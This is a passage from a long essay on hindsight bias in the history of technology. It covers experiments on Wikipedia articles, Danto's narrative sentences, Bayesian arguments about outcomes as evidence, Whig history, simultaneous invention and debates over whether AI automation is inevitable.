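To find out whether the slant comes from the writers, the same researchers gave 176 people eleven invented newspaper cuttings about a dam in the Pyrenees. Some cuttings praised its modern construction, while others reported protests over its safety. In half the conditions, participants also received a cutting reporting that the dam had collapsed. Participants then wrote a Wikipedia-style article, alone or in groups of three. The researchers asked those who knew of the collapse to disregard it, but they still put its likelihood at 21.7 per cent, against 7.1 per cent for the others. Raters who did not know which participants had read about the collapse also found those participants' articles more suggestive of a disaster, at 2.49 against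 1.92 on the five-point scale. Writing in groups neither reduced nor increased the slant.

### Whether readers take over the slant

Readers can pick up hindsight bias from Wikipedia articles written after an event, although the evidence is mixed. In one study, 135 people judged a 2009 accident that killed 75 people at a Siberian hydroelectric station. One group read only general information about the station, another also learned of the accident, and a third read the Wikipedia article written afterwards.

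| Average judgement | General information only | Also told of the accident | Read the later article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the accident | 17.5% | 18.5% | 25.8% |
| Inevitability (1 to 5) | 2.36 | 2.82 | 3.27 |
| Foreseeability (1 to 5) | 1.96 | 2.08 | 2.32 |

Reading the article clearly added to the sense of inevitability. The extra increases in perceived likelihood and foreseeability were small enough to be due to chance. The article contained much more information than the short texts, so the study cannot separate the effect of the article's slant from that of its detail.

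A larger study with the Fukushima article had a better comparison, because all 446 participants read a full article, either the version from just before the disaster or the one from eight weeks after. They came from six countries and had all heard of the disaster. Those who read the later version rated the disaster about 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale and somewhat more foreseeable, but no more inevitable. Slanted articles influenced readers in both studies, but the component of hindsight bias that changed was different. Historians of technology might likewise pick up some of the bias from earlier histories, before forming any view of the original documents.

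### Danto's narrative sentences

Some statements in histories depend on later events without being biased. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. The philosopher Arthur Danto called such statements narrative sentences. They describe an earlier event by referring to a later one, so historians can write them only after the later event. "Rosenblatt's perceptron was a first step towards today's neural networks" is another example. A historian who avoided all such sentences could not call anything a forerunner, a breakthrough or a false start.

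In his *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse it without limit. Even this chronicler could not write the history of the present, because the significance of an event depends on what follows. To understand the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789 as later historians would, the chronicler would have needed to foresee the French Revolution and the change it brought to ideas of sovereignty.

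A narrative sentence does not imply that anyone at the time intended or expected the later event, or even that it was likely. Rosenblatt could have taken a first step towards modern AI while pursuing a different goal. A writer shows hindsight bias by concluding, because something turned out to be the first step, that the next steps were bound to follow or that people at the time should have seen where it led.

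### Cables that entered the official history

Danto's argument allows that people can sometimes guess correctly which events of their own time historians will consider important. People hailed the moon landing as historic at once, and historians still agree. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested how often such guesses succeed, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its posts exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy.

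The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time by combining 22 pieces of information attached to it into a score, such as its secrecy and whether its author had marked it for the president or secretary of state. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables dealt with major events such as the Iranian Revolution. The score separated the selected cables well from an equal number of others, but it worked poorly in the full archive, where unimportant cables were far more numerous.

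The researchers then built a machine-learning model to stand in for the ideal chronicler, and this model also used the text of the cables. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and tested it on cables from 1979. The official history includes 168 of the roughly 320,000 cables from that year.

| 1979 cables | Importance at the time | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
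| Flagged and later selected | 17 | 27 |
| Selected but not flagged | 151 | 141 |

Historians selected about 1 in 1,900 of the cables from 1979, about 1 in 45 of those flagged by their importance at the time, and about 1 in 7 of those the model flagged. Both methods did far better than chance but still missed more than 80 per cent of the cables that historians selected. The model's false alarms look less serious because 83 of the 173 concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged. Its misses are closer to what Danto had in mind. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative message about a policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

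Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively correct, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that significance is very hard to predict when insignificant events vastly outnumber significant ones. A diplomat who marks a cable as urgent is not forecasting what historians will think of it in thirty years, and two historians had to decide how much weight each marking deserved. The official selection is also an imperfect standard, because its editors may have printed one cable to represent several. Most importantly, a mismatch between the diplomats' and editors' judgements does not show which is mistaken. The editors may have recognised importance that nobody could have seen in 1979, or they may have favoured cables that fitted the later story.

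Other researchers are using State Department cables to check claims made in hindsight. In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) analysed cables from before the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They challenge the assumption that warning signs are always available before an intelligence failure and that officials ignore them.

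### Professional historians

None of these researchers measured hindsight bias in professional historians of technology. Von der Beck warns historians to guard against it but did not test any. The official historians in the cable study provided the standard of importance and were not tested themselves.

Historians might do better or worse than the people in these studies. They know their subject and can read documents from before the outcome, which should help them recover what people expected. But they also routinely construct coherent causal explanations, which make an outcome seem inevitable. A direct test could apply Fischhoff's design to historians, using documents on an invention so obscure that they don't already know its fate, and compare the accounts they write as well as their estimates.

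## When learning the outcome should change your view of the past

Using Fischhoff's experimental design with historians would show how much knowing an outcome shifts their judgements, but not how much of that shift is a mistake, because outcomes are evidence about the situation that produced them. In *Finding Error*, the law professor Chris Sanchirico (2003) gives the example of a die that lands on six ten times in a row. Anyone who sees this should conclude that the die was probably loaded before the first throw.

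Fischhoff conceded in 1975 that learning an outcome can justify changing one's view of the past. He imagined a judge who already knows of four wars indistinguishable from the Gurkha war, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that the Gurkhas won this war too, the judge may properly raise the probability above 50 per cent, since simple counting now gives three wins in five, or 60 per cent. The victory might also show how badly the heat and cold had hurt the British, which would justify changing the relevance ratings. The shifts in his first experiment, Fischhoff wrote, "could conceivably reflect what judges learn from outcome reports". He doubted this because of remarks by scholars such as Florovsky and Tawney, but the first experiment did not rule it out.

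### Three questions about the past

"How likely was it?" can be a question about at least three things: the chance of the event given everything true at the time, including facts nobody knew; what the evidence of the time supported; or what people then believed. Suppose a bridge with a hidden crack collapses. The chance of a collapse may have been high even though every inspection report suggested the bridge was safe, and the engineers may have been more or less worried than the reports warranted. The collapse is strong evidence about the crack, weaker evidence about the reports, and weaker still about the engineers' state of mind.

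The three questions correspond roughly to the three components of hindsight bias. Inevitability concerns how likely the outcome was, foreseeability concerns the evidence available beforehand, and memory distortion concerns what one believed beforehand. An answer to one question is often wrong for another.

### A project with an unknown chance of success

Suppose a firm's engineers think a project has either an 80 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of success, depending on how a new material behaves. They consider the two equally likely, so they forecast a 50 per cent chance. The project succeeds. What should they now think the chance of success was?

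Of 100 such projects, 50 would have an 80 per cent chance of success, and 40 of those would succeed. The other 50 would have a 20 per cent chance, and 10 would succeed. The best estimate of a successful project's original chance is the average over all 50 successes, which is 68 per cent. For a failed project, the same reasoning gives 32 per cent.

The engineers' forecast of 50 per cent was still right when they made it. Half of the 100 projects succeed, and the engineers could not have worked out from what they knew which kind they had. The forecast looks wrong only to someone who considers the successes alone, where it seems too low, or the failures alone, where it seems too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about forecasts of shop sales, which were unavoidably too high for every item that did not sell on a given day. Since historians of technology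 write mostly about inventions that succeeded, even well-judged forecasts will tend to look too low in their books.

The general rule, for any spread of possible chances, is:

New estimate = old mean + (variance of the chance ÷ old mean)

The old mean is the forecast. The variance is the average squared distance between the possible chances and that mean, so it measures how unsure the forecaster was about the chance. In the example, each possible chance lies 0.3 from the mean, so the variance is 0.09 and the new mean is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if we weight each possible chance *p* by the probability of success it implies, which is *p* itself. The new mean is then the old average of *p*² divided by the old mean, and the old average of *p*² equals the old mean squared plus the variance.

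If the variance is zero, the estimate should not move. A fair coin that landed heads still had a 50 per cent chance of doing so. People seem to follow this rule. *Decomposing Hindsight Bias* (Kelman, Fallas and Folger, 1998) found that people who could easily calculate the earlier probability of an outcome did not revise it when they learned what had happened. People revised their estimates only when they had been unable to calculate the probability, or when they learned that the outcome came from some imperceptible feature of the starting situation rather than from luck.

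At the other extreme, suppose the forecaster thought the chance was either zero or 100 per cent. One success then raises the estimate to 100 per cent. A single outcome can justify concluding that something was inevitable, but only for someone who already believed the matter was settled one way or the other, as philosophical determinists believe about everything.

### Whether the Gurkha results were too large

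The rule gives a rough check on Fischhoff's first experiment. The average rise was 10.8 points, from an average starting point of 25 per cent because there were four possible endings. That rise is justified only if a reader's uncertainty about the chance had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 16 points, as it would if the reader found chances of 9 and 41 per cent equally credible. That much uncertainty does not seem excessive for a student who has read 150 words about an unfamiliar war.

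The largest shift is harder to defend. The average estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8 to 57.2 per cent. To justify that rise, a reader's uncertainty about the probability would need a standard deviation of about 28 points, as if 6 and 62 per cent had seemed equally credible. But the largest of 24 differences is probably partly due to chance. The rule also applies to each person's own uncertainty, which Fischhoff did not ask the students about, so group averages can't show whether the shift was justified. Most of the endings were false, but that doesn't affect the argument because the students had no reason to distrust them.

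Fischhoff, however, asked for the probability "in the light of the information appearing in the passage", which sounds like a question about the evidence, and the passage was the same whoever won. Some students may instead have answered a question about the chance of the outcome. In the two groups where he asked what students had relied on, those who knew an ending reported relying less on the passage, and more on outside knowledge, than those who did not.

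### Hedden's argument

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that learning an outcome can also rightly change a person's view of the earlier evidence. He defines hindsight bias as being more confident that someone's evidence supported a hypothesis when you know the hypothesis is true than when you don't. He gives two independent arguments that this is often perfectly rational.

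One argument is about evidence that the later judge has not seen:

1. People who judge an event afterwards rarely have all the evidence that people had at the time.
2. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it.
3. So the fact that an event happened is some reason to think that the unseen evidence pointed towards it.

Hedden's examples are a railway employee who knows a dangerous stretch of track and a therapist who has met a violent patient. Both have observed things that no case summary can convey. Hedden acknowledges that the argument fails where someone has planted misleading evidence.

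Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case in which a police officer killed a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that the missing weapon was irrelevant, because jurors must not know more than the officer knew when he fired. The dissenters thought it was evidence about what the officer saw, since it could help jurors decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's account of it. Wittlin's own rule is that an outcome counts as evidence to the extent that it was more likely under one side's story than under the other's.

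Hedden's other argument applies even to a judge who has every document:

1. A person can have all the evidence and still be unsure how strongly it supports a hypothesis.
2. Learning that the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis should make that person more confident that it is true.
3. This relation is symmetrical: if A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable.
4. So learning that the hypothesis is true should make the person more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

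He imagines someone with raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the statistical analysis. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9 per cent chance of the cancer, and the other gives a 0.1 per cent chance. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right. The outcome gives the analyst a better idea of what the same data supported all along.

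The philosopher Aaron Bronfman reaches a similar conclusion in *Rationality in Hindsight*. He treats claims about what it was rational to expect as hypotheses that make predictions. For example, if it was rational to expect a basketball star to stay with his team, he probably stays, so his leaving counts somewhat against the claim that it was rational to expect him to stay.

### Objections

One possible objection is that a perfect reasoner would always know exactly what the evidence supports, so Hedden's second argument excuses the bias only in people who reason imperfectly. Hedden replies that everyone reasons imperfectly, and that a bias resulting from this is hardly an embarrassment. He also doubts that a perfect reasoner would always know what the evidence supports. If she proved a theorem and then learned that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed logical errors in 99 per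 cent of people, she should doubt her proof even if she happened to be immune. The objection matters less to historians than to philosophers, because historians are not perfect reasoners.

It may also seem unfair to criticise a forecast because of something the forecaster could not have known, a worry Bronfman raises against his own view. This is not unfair if the outcome is used only as evidence about the earlier reasoning, which must still be judged by the information available at the time. The engineers who said 50 per cent had reasoned well, and their project's success does not make them worse forecasters.

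*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), a reply to Hedden in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*, argues that psychologists often recognise his principles and design their studies accordingly, and that ample evidence of real bias remains. In Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, for example, participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, which should have stopped them from treating the outcome as a clue to evidence they hadn't seen. Sanchirico is not sure that it did. Some of the decisions were a doctor's, and participants may have assumed that the doctor had medical training and knew things about the patient that the description left out. Even people who have all the evidence can be honestly unsure what it supports.

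The most serious difficulty is that Hedden shows the estimate should often rise, but not by how much. The philosopher Nick Hughes, in *Evidence and Bias*, points out that even if Hedden is right, people might systematically overestimate what an outcome reveals. Hedden accepts this and calls his defence partial. Sanchirico adds that jurors might instead make too little legitimate use of an outcome. Their hindsight bias might then happen to supply the missing adjustment, and removing it would make their verdicts worse.

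### What other people believed

Sanchirico sketches an experiment that shows that an outcome can be weak evidence of other people's beliefs. One urn holds 75 red and 25 black balls, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick an urn, then draws a ball that only Group 1 sees. Group 1 writes down how confident it is that the urn is the mostly red one, and the experimenter puts the ball back. Everyone then sees a second ball drawn from the same urn, in this example a red one.

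Group 2 should now be 75 per cent confident that the urn is mostly red, up from 50. It should also revise its estimate of how confident Group 1 was before the second draw, but by much less. Group 1 would have been 75 per cent confident if its private ball was red and 25 per cent if it was black. The public red ball raises the probability that the private ball was red from 50 to 62.5 per cent, so Group 2's best estimate of Group 1's earlier confidence rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. If Group 2 can read what Group 1 wrote down, the public ball gives it no reason to revise that estimate.

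This makes the 8.7-point overestimate by students guessing other students' answers in Fischhoff's third experiment harder to justify than the shifts in his first. If the uninformed students' average answers were well calibrated, a shift of that size would be reasonable only for someone whose uncertainty about those averages had a standard deviation of about 15 points. As a group, students who hadn't been told an ending guessed the averages to within about 3.5 points. Individual guesses must have been less accurate, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is hard to see why the informed students should have been so unsure.

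### One's own earlier forecast

Misremembering a forecast looks like an error, and Sanchirico considers the related mistake in Fischhoff's second experiment, using an outcome to say what you would have thought without it, irrational. *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends Hedden's reasoning even to misremembered forecasts. It argues that people are often unsure how confident they are, and that if they trust their own judgement, they should expect to have been more confident in things that turned out to be true. Learning that something is true should then raise their estimate of how confident they were in it. Commenters replied that a stated forecast is a known number, and one wrote that discovering the right answers after an exam does not allow us to claim that we really knew them.

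The commenters are right that an outcome in June doesn't change a forecast of 60 per cent recorded in January. As is acknowledged in the post, the shift is irrational for anyone certain of their earlier judgement. But when people have forgotten their estimate, a number they have seen since can reasonably affect what they recall. In *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias*, Wilson, Arora and colleagues model recall as a statistical problem in which people combine a hazy memory of their estimate with the new number. The hazier the memory, the more weight the new number deserves, and if the memory is exact it deserves none. The model also reproduces an experimental finding that the bias grows as the new number gets further from the original estimate, then shrinks once the number becomes implausible.

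A forecast reconstructed this way may be a sensible guess, but it is useless for judging the forecaster because it is partly based on the outcome.

### Learning from an outcome and being misled by it

Historians can learn from an outcome when it settles something that was uncertain, provided they change their estimate no more than that uncertainty allows. They go wrong when they apply the new estimate to a different question, especially when they credit people at the time with knowledge that only the outcome revealed. They also go wrong when they count the same outcome more than once, since ten books about one successful invention still describe only one success.

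The later success of neural networks is good evidence that the perceptron approach had more potential in 1958 than its opponents allowed in the late 1960s. It is much weaker evidence that the demonstration in Washington gave a careful reader grounds to expect that success, which came decades later and on far more powerful computers. Where the Navy and its critics wrote down their expectations, a historian can read them, so the later success can add very little about what they expected.

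## Whig history and the claim that technologies are inevitable

Historians had a name for something close to hindsight bias decades before psychologists measured it. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) accused historians of siding with the people whose causes had led to the present. The Whigs were the English party of parliament and reform, and in Butterfield's view the standard histories treated them and the Protestants as friends of progress and their opponents as its enemies. The historians' own politics did not fully explain this. The nineteenth-century historian Henry Hallam bitterly opposed the Great Reform Bill, yet he had no sympathy for people in earlier centuries who had resisted change as he did.

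Butterfield blamed much of whig history on abridgement. History becomes "more whig in proportion as it becomes more abridged", he wrote. Specialists keep correcting the details of the old story, but writers of general surveys add these corrections without changing its outline. A historian with one page for the telephone will keep Alexander Graham Bell and drop the inventors whose telephones did not succeed. Butterfield did not think a second history written from the losers' side would fix this, since adding the prosecution's speech to the defence's does not produce a true account.

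Tawney's complaint that historians push the defeated forces into the background came from his work on the English countryside in the sixteenth century, when landlords merged small farms into great estates. He argued that an observer in about 1500, looking back over the previous century, would have expected the small farmers to go on prospering. The estates look like the natural next stage to people who know what happened. Tawney compared history to a stream that slightly different ground could have sent down another channel.

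### Explaining success and failure in the same terms

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, turned this complaint into a rule for the sociology of technology. They borrowed the rule from the sociologist David Bloor, who wanted his colleagues to explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause. On this view, belief in X-rays needs the same sort of explanation as belief in N-rays, a nonexistent radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903. Applied to technology, this symmetry rule requires historians to explain successful and failed devices in the same terms. They may not use a device's success to explain its success, as people often do when they say it won because it was better.

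Many histories of plastics open with the excellent properties of Bakelite, a synthetic resin whose manufacturing process Leo Baekeland published in 1909. According to Pinch and Bijker, hardly anyone recognised its merits for about ten years, and the market for synthetic plastics got worse during the First World War. In 1918 sellers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of Bakelite's ingredients, which made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker leave open whether it would have become prominent without the cheap phenol. Bakelite had had the same useful properties since 1909, so those properties alone can't explain why it became more successful after 1918.

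Bloor's programme looked to society, not nature, for the causes of belief, which is further than a historian of technology needs to go. Some machines fail because they don't work. Later success can also be evidence of what a device could do all along, for the reasons Hedden gives. The rule is most useful as a check on research. A historian who credits the winner's success to low cost should also have looked up what the losers cost, and in 1984 few had done so. Pinch and Bijker cite a count of only nine articles on failed innovations in 25 volumes of *Technology and Culture*.

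### Whether historians can do without the present

Butterfield did not always follow his own advice. Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, notes that Butterfield's 1949 history of modern science ranked the Scientific Revolution above everything since the rise of Christianity. Paul Gottfried, a historian of political thought, finds a Whiggish spirit even in the 1931 book, where Butterfield calls constitutional government and religious liberty the joint achievement of Whigs and Tories, who assisted "in spite of themselves". This account is kinder, but it still describes both parties as working towards the present.

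Such lapses are hard to avoid, because historians have to leave almost everything out and need some principle for choosing what to keep. The American historian C. H. McIlwain described a common view that each generation will pick out the parts of the past that concern it most, and noted that some of his colleagues thought it should. Historians also use what Danto called narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to later ones. Knowing about later events can also be useful. A historian of the perceptron who knows how neural networks developed can better decide which of Rosenblatt's technical choices to examine closely.

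Historians can use present interests to decide which inventions are worth studying, but not to explain why an invention succeeded. A historian who chose Bakelite because plastics are everywhere today has all the more reason to find out what celluloid makers were doing in 1915.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that something like it would have come eventually, that it would have come by a certain date, that it would have taken the form it did, or that it was bound to have the social effects it had. The first claim is much easier to defend than the others, and writers often present evidence for it as if it supported them too.

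The air-filled tyre is a good example because two people invented it. The Scottish engineer Robert Thomson patented one in 1845. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast who seems not to have known about Thomson's patent, patented his own in 1888, so somebody would probably have thought of the idea sooner or later. But the patents came 43 years apart, which suggests that nothing fixed the date. The designs also differed, as Thomson's tyres were covered in leather and meant for horse-drawn carriages, while Dunlop's were rubber and made for cycles.

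The tyres' effects differed even more, since Thomson's had almost none. Dunlop saw his as a cure for vibration, according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the history of the bicycle. Few people liked it at first, partly because it was ugly, and racing cyclists did not care about vibration. The tyre won the racers over because it made them faster, and by about 1898 people took for granted that a bicycle had air tyres and a diamond-shaped frame. Nobody could have predicted this from Thomson's patent, however well they understood the device.

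### The argument from simultaneous invention

The best-known evidence for inevitability is simultaneous invention, when several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, for example, lawyers for Bell and for his rival Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) relied largely on a list of 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor, but that nobody can foresee it. Leipzig's disappointed supporters likewise saw the outcome of their Olympic bid, in hindsight, as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

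By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 250 cases of discoveries made independently by more than one person. He thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. Merton (1963) also noted that many people, including Marxists and anti-Marxists, had repeatedly pointed out this pattern over the previous century and a half, so multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the writer Kevin Kelly added evidence from separate continents, whose peoples had developed similar tools in a similar order. Kelly considered the broad outline of technology inevitable, but not its details.

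Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further. They are writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they maintain that much the same technologies will arrive, in much the same order and form, whatever people choose. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Their case runs roughly as follows:

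1. Independent inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, and isolated societies arrive at the same basic technologies.
2. This happens because inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, and because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. So if one inventor or society does not develop a technology, another soon will.
4. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
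5. So people can hasten or delay technological change but can't alter its course, and AI that fully replaces human workers will come.

Like Tawney, Barnett and colleagues compare history to a stream. Their stream reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people build. The two comparisons are compatible, because a stream can be certain to reach the valley floor even if its route depends on a few rocks near the top.

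### Whether the duplicates are the same invention

How many duplicates an invention has depends on how broadly one describes it. Many people invented an "electric light", but few invented a lamp much like Edison's. The writer Brian Potter (2025) faced this problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, when he checked about 190 historic inventions for duplicates. He counted workable descriptions and serious attempts as well as successes. The transistor therefore counts as a multiple invention because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, although he probably never built one and almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. Potter also includes the steam turbines of Charles Parsons and Carl Gustaf de Laval, though he notes that they were different types.

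Photography is on the list too. Louis Daguerre's process produced a single picture on a metal plate, while Henry Talbot's produced a paper negative from which people could print any number of copies. If Talbot had never lived, the world would still have had photographs in the 1840s, but perhaps not cheap copies of them. Scientific discoveries that are counted as the same can also differ. A researcher who studies papers reporting the same discovery writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some of these "paper twins" are more identical than others.

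The duplicate inventions must also be independent. Thomas Hancock, who is sometimes named alongside Charles Goodyear as an inventor of vulcanised rubber, apparently started work after examining one of Goodyear's samples. Potter tried to leave out copies of this kind, but admits that the surviving evidence often doesn't show what each inventor knew.

Even when two people independently invent exactly the same thing, that shows only that neither was indispensable. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines separately in the 1930s, but they had learned much the same physics and their countries were both rearming. If either man had never worked on it, there would still have been a jet engine by about 1940, but we can't infer from their example what would have happened without rearmament.

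A better test of inevitability is whether people in different circumstances make the same discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes research on the First World War, which split scientists into two camps with little access to each other's journals. The topics of their papers diverged more with each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely studied. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Clancy adds that the most important ideas may have diverged less than the rest, because more people were looking for them.

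### How common duplication is

Lists of duplicates show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often, because the people who compile them don't count inventions made only once. Clancy collected several attempts to measure the rate, and Potter set out to measure it himself.

| What researchers counted | Share with a duplicate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, surveyed in 1966 | about 2.5% | Clancy |
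| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% | Clancy |
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | 0.02% at most | Clancy |
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970: successes or near-successes | 38% | Potter |
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970: any serious effort or workable description | 55% | Potter |

The patent figure covers only formal disputes over who invented something first, so it probably misses many duplicates. Differences in importance probably explain most of the remaining gap. Potter took his sample from a Wikipedia list of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history, and important problems attract more people. In the protein study, papers on structures that several teams had found received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

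Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if an inventor gave up. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish the same idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. If an important idea has a yearly chance of 10 per cent, it is 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which it may not. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of science and technology is fairly robust, while the position of the branches and twigs is not.

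Mark Lemley makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show nearly simultaneous invention for almost all of them. Potter's count does not support "almost all", since he found no second effort of any kind for 85 of his 190 inventions. Lemley says that the exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. The world could most easily have gone without these inventions, because nobody else was trying to make them.

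Potter's percentages come from a list of inventions that later generations considered important, so they unavoidably leave out important inventions that nobody has made. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people work on them at the time. Potter replies that his list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and that its rate of duplication is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate the rate for those inventions separately.

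### Prerequisites identified after the fact

A fair test of whether inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist would need a list of prerequisites written before the invention. In practice people write the list afterwards, and when an invention seems late they can add something that arrived shortly before it. A determinist could say that Thomson's tyre failed because practical bicycles did not yet exist. This may well be true, but in 1845 nobody would have named the bicycle as a prerequisite for the air-filled tyre.

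Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, as an example. They infer from the revenues of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power for such a model first became available in about 2020. If computing power was the last thing missing, GPT-4 appears to have followed soon after it became possible. Luke Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, emphasises decisions that also sped up AI. Google published the transformer, the design on which models like GPT-4 run, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI. If these decisions count as prerequisites, then the arrival of the prerequisites itself depended on what people chose to do.

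Some inventions seem to have been possible long before anyone made them. Another essay by Potter, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, the maser's scientific and technical predecessors had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them.

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed independently. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, although the Maya built raised and paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods but never to pull carts. Porters may still have worked better than wheelbarrows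 on steep ground, so the usual explanation could be partly right. Even so, Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently, and it did not lead to wheeled transport.

Drago's other examples include an ancient Greek machine for astronomical calculations, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. These are good evidence that technologies don't arrive on a fixed timetable, but weak evidence against the claim that they arrive eventually, because complex clockwork and strong concrete did both return. Drago anticipates this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, since a prediction without a deadline can always come true later.

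### Whether people can steer technology

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held some technologies back. They say that the United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal, oil and gas, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence against their claim. In their view, the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. Drago objects that this narrows the original claim and protects it from refutation, since a determinist can always say that an undeveloped technology must have offered too small an advantage. Determinists could avoid this problem by naming the decisive technologies in advance, with dates. Barnett and colleagues name full automation but give no date.

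They also cite historical controls that failed. Catholic monarchs censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet anyway. All three technologies already existed, so these failures suggest that useful technologies are hard to confine, but they can't show that somebody was bound to invent them. The printing example is weaker still, because the monarchs were trying to control what people printed, not get rid of the press.

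Drago argues that renewable energy shows that steering technology works. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power before either was competitive, and both can now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Barnett and colleagues could reply that energy has always had substitutes, so their argument allows for choice in that case. But if public funding can determine which source of energy becomes cheap first, technologies do not all arrive in a fixed order.

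Drago also questions Mechanize's motives. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and he asks why anyone would need to work for the inevitable. He compares the writers to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The charge is less damaging than it sounds, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can choose to hasten automation. Recruiting engineers is consistent with that view, though it implies that the date is not fixed. Drago has interests of his own, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI meant to keep people in work, but neither side's business plans affect whether its argument is sound.

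### What survives of the determinist case

Much of the determinist case still holds, especially for technologies whose value people can see in advance. When many capable groups want the same technology and no substitute will do, the loss of one inventor hardly matters, and if one group abstains, another will probably go ahead. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made an argument of this kind in 2015, suggesting that technology looks most like an independent force over long periods and among competing states or firms, because those that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose to those that adopt it. In this account the pressure to adopt comes from rivalry between people, so an agreement that reduced the rivalry would also weaken the pressure.

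Simultaneous invention supports the claim that some version of a technology will come, and sometimes a rough date as well. It gives much less support to claims about the technology's form and social effects, which are usually what people argue about. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring new medicines and great abundance, but the fact that two people invented the telephone is not evidence either way.

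### Moore's law

Some trends in technology look inevitable partly because people set out to keep them going. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, leading to a chip with 65,000 components. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling about every two years. The trend, which became known as Moore's law, continued for decades and makes a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

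Chip makers were also looking at the graph of Moore's law. A new chip depends on lenses, chemicals and machines from many suppliers, each of which has to start work years ahead. From the 1990s the industry used the forecast as a schedule, publishing detailed roadmaps of what each part of the process would have to achieve, and by when, for the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling. Suppliers could invest in a new machine because they expected everyone else's to be ready at the same time. Moore said that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace.

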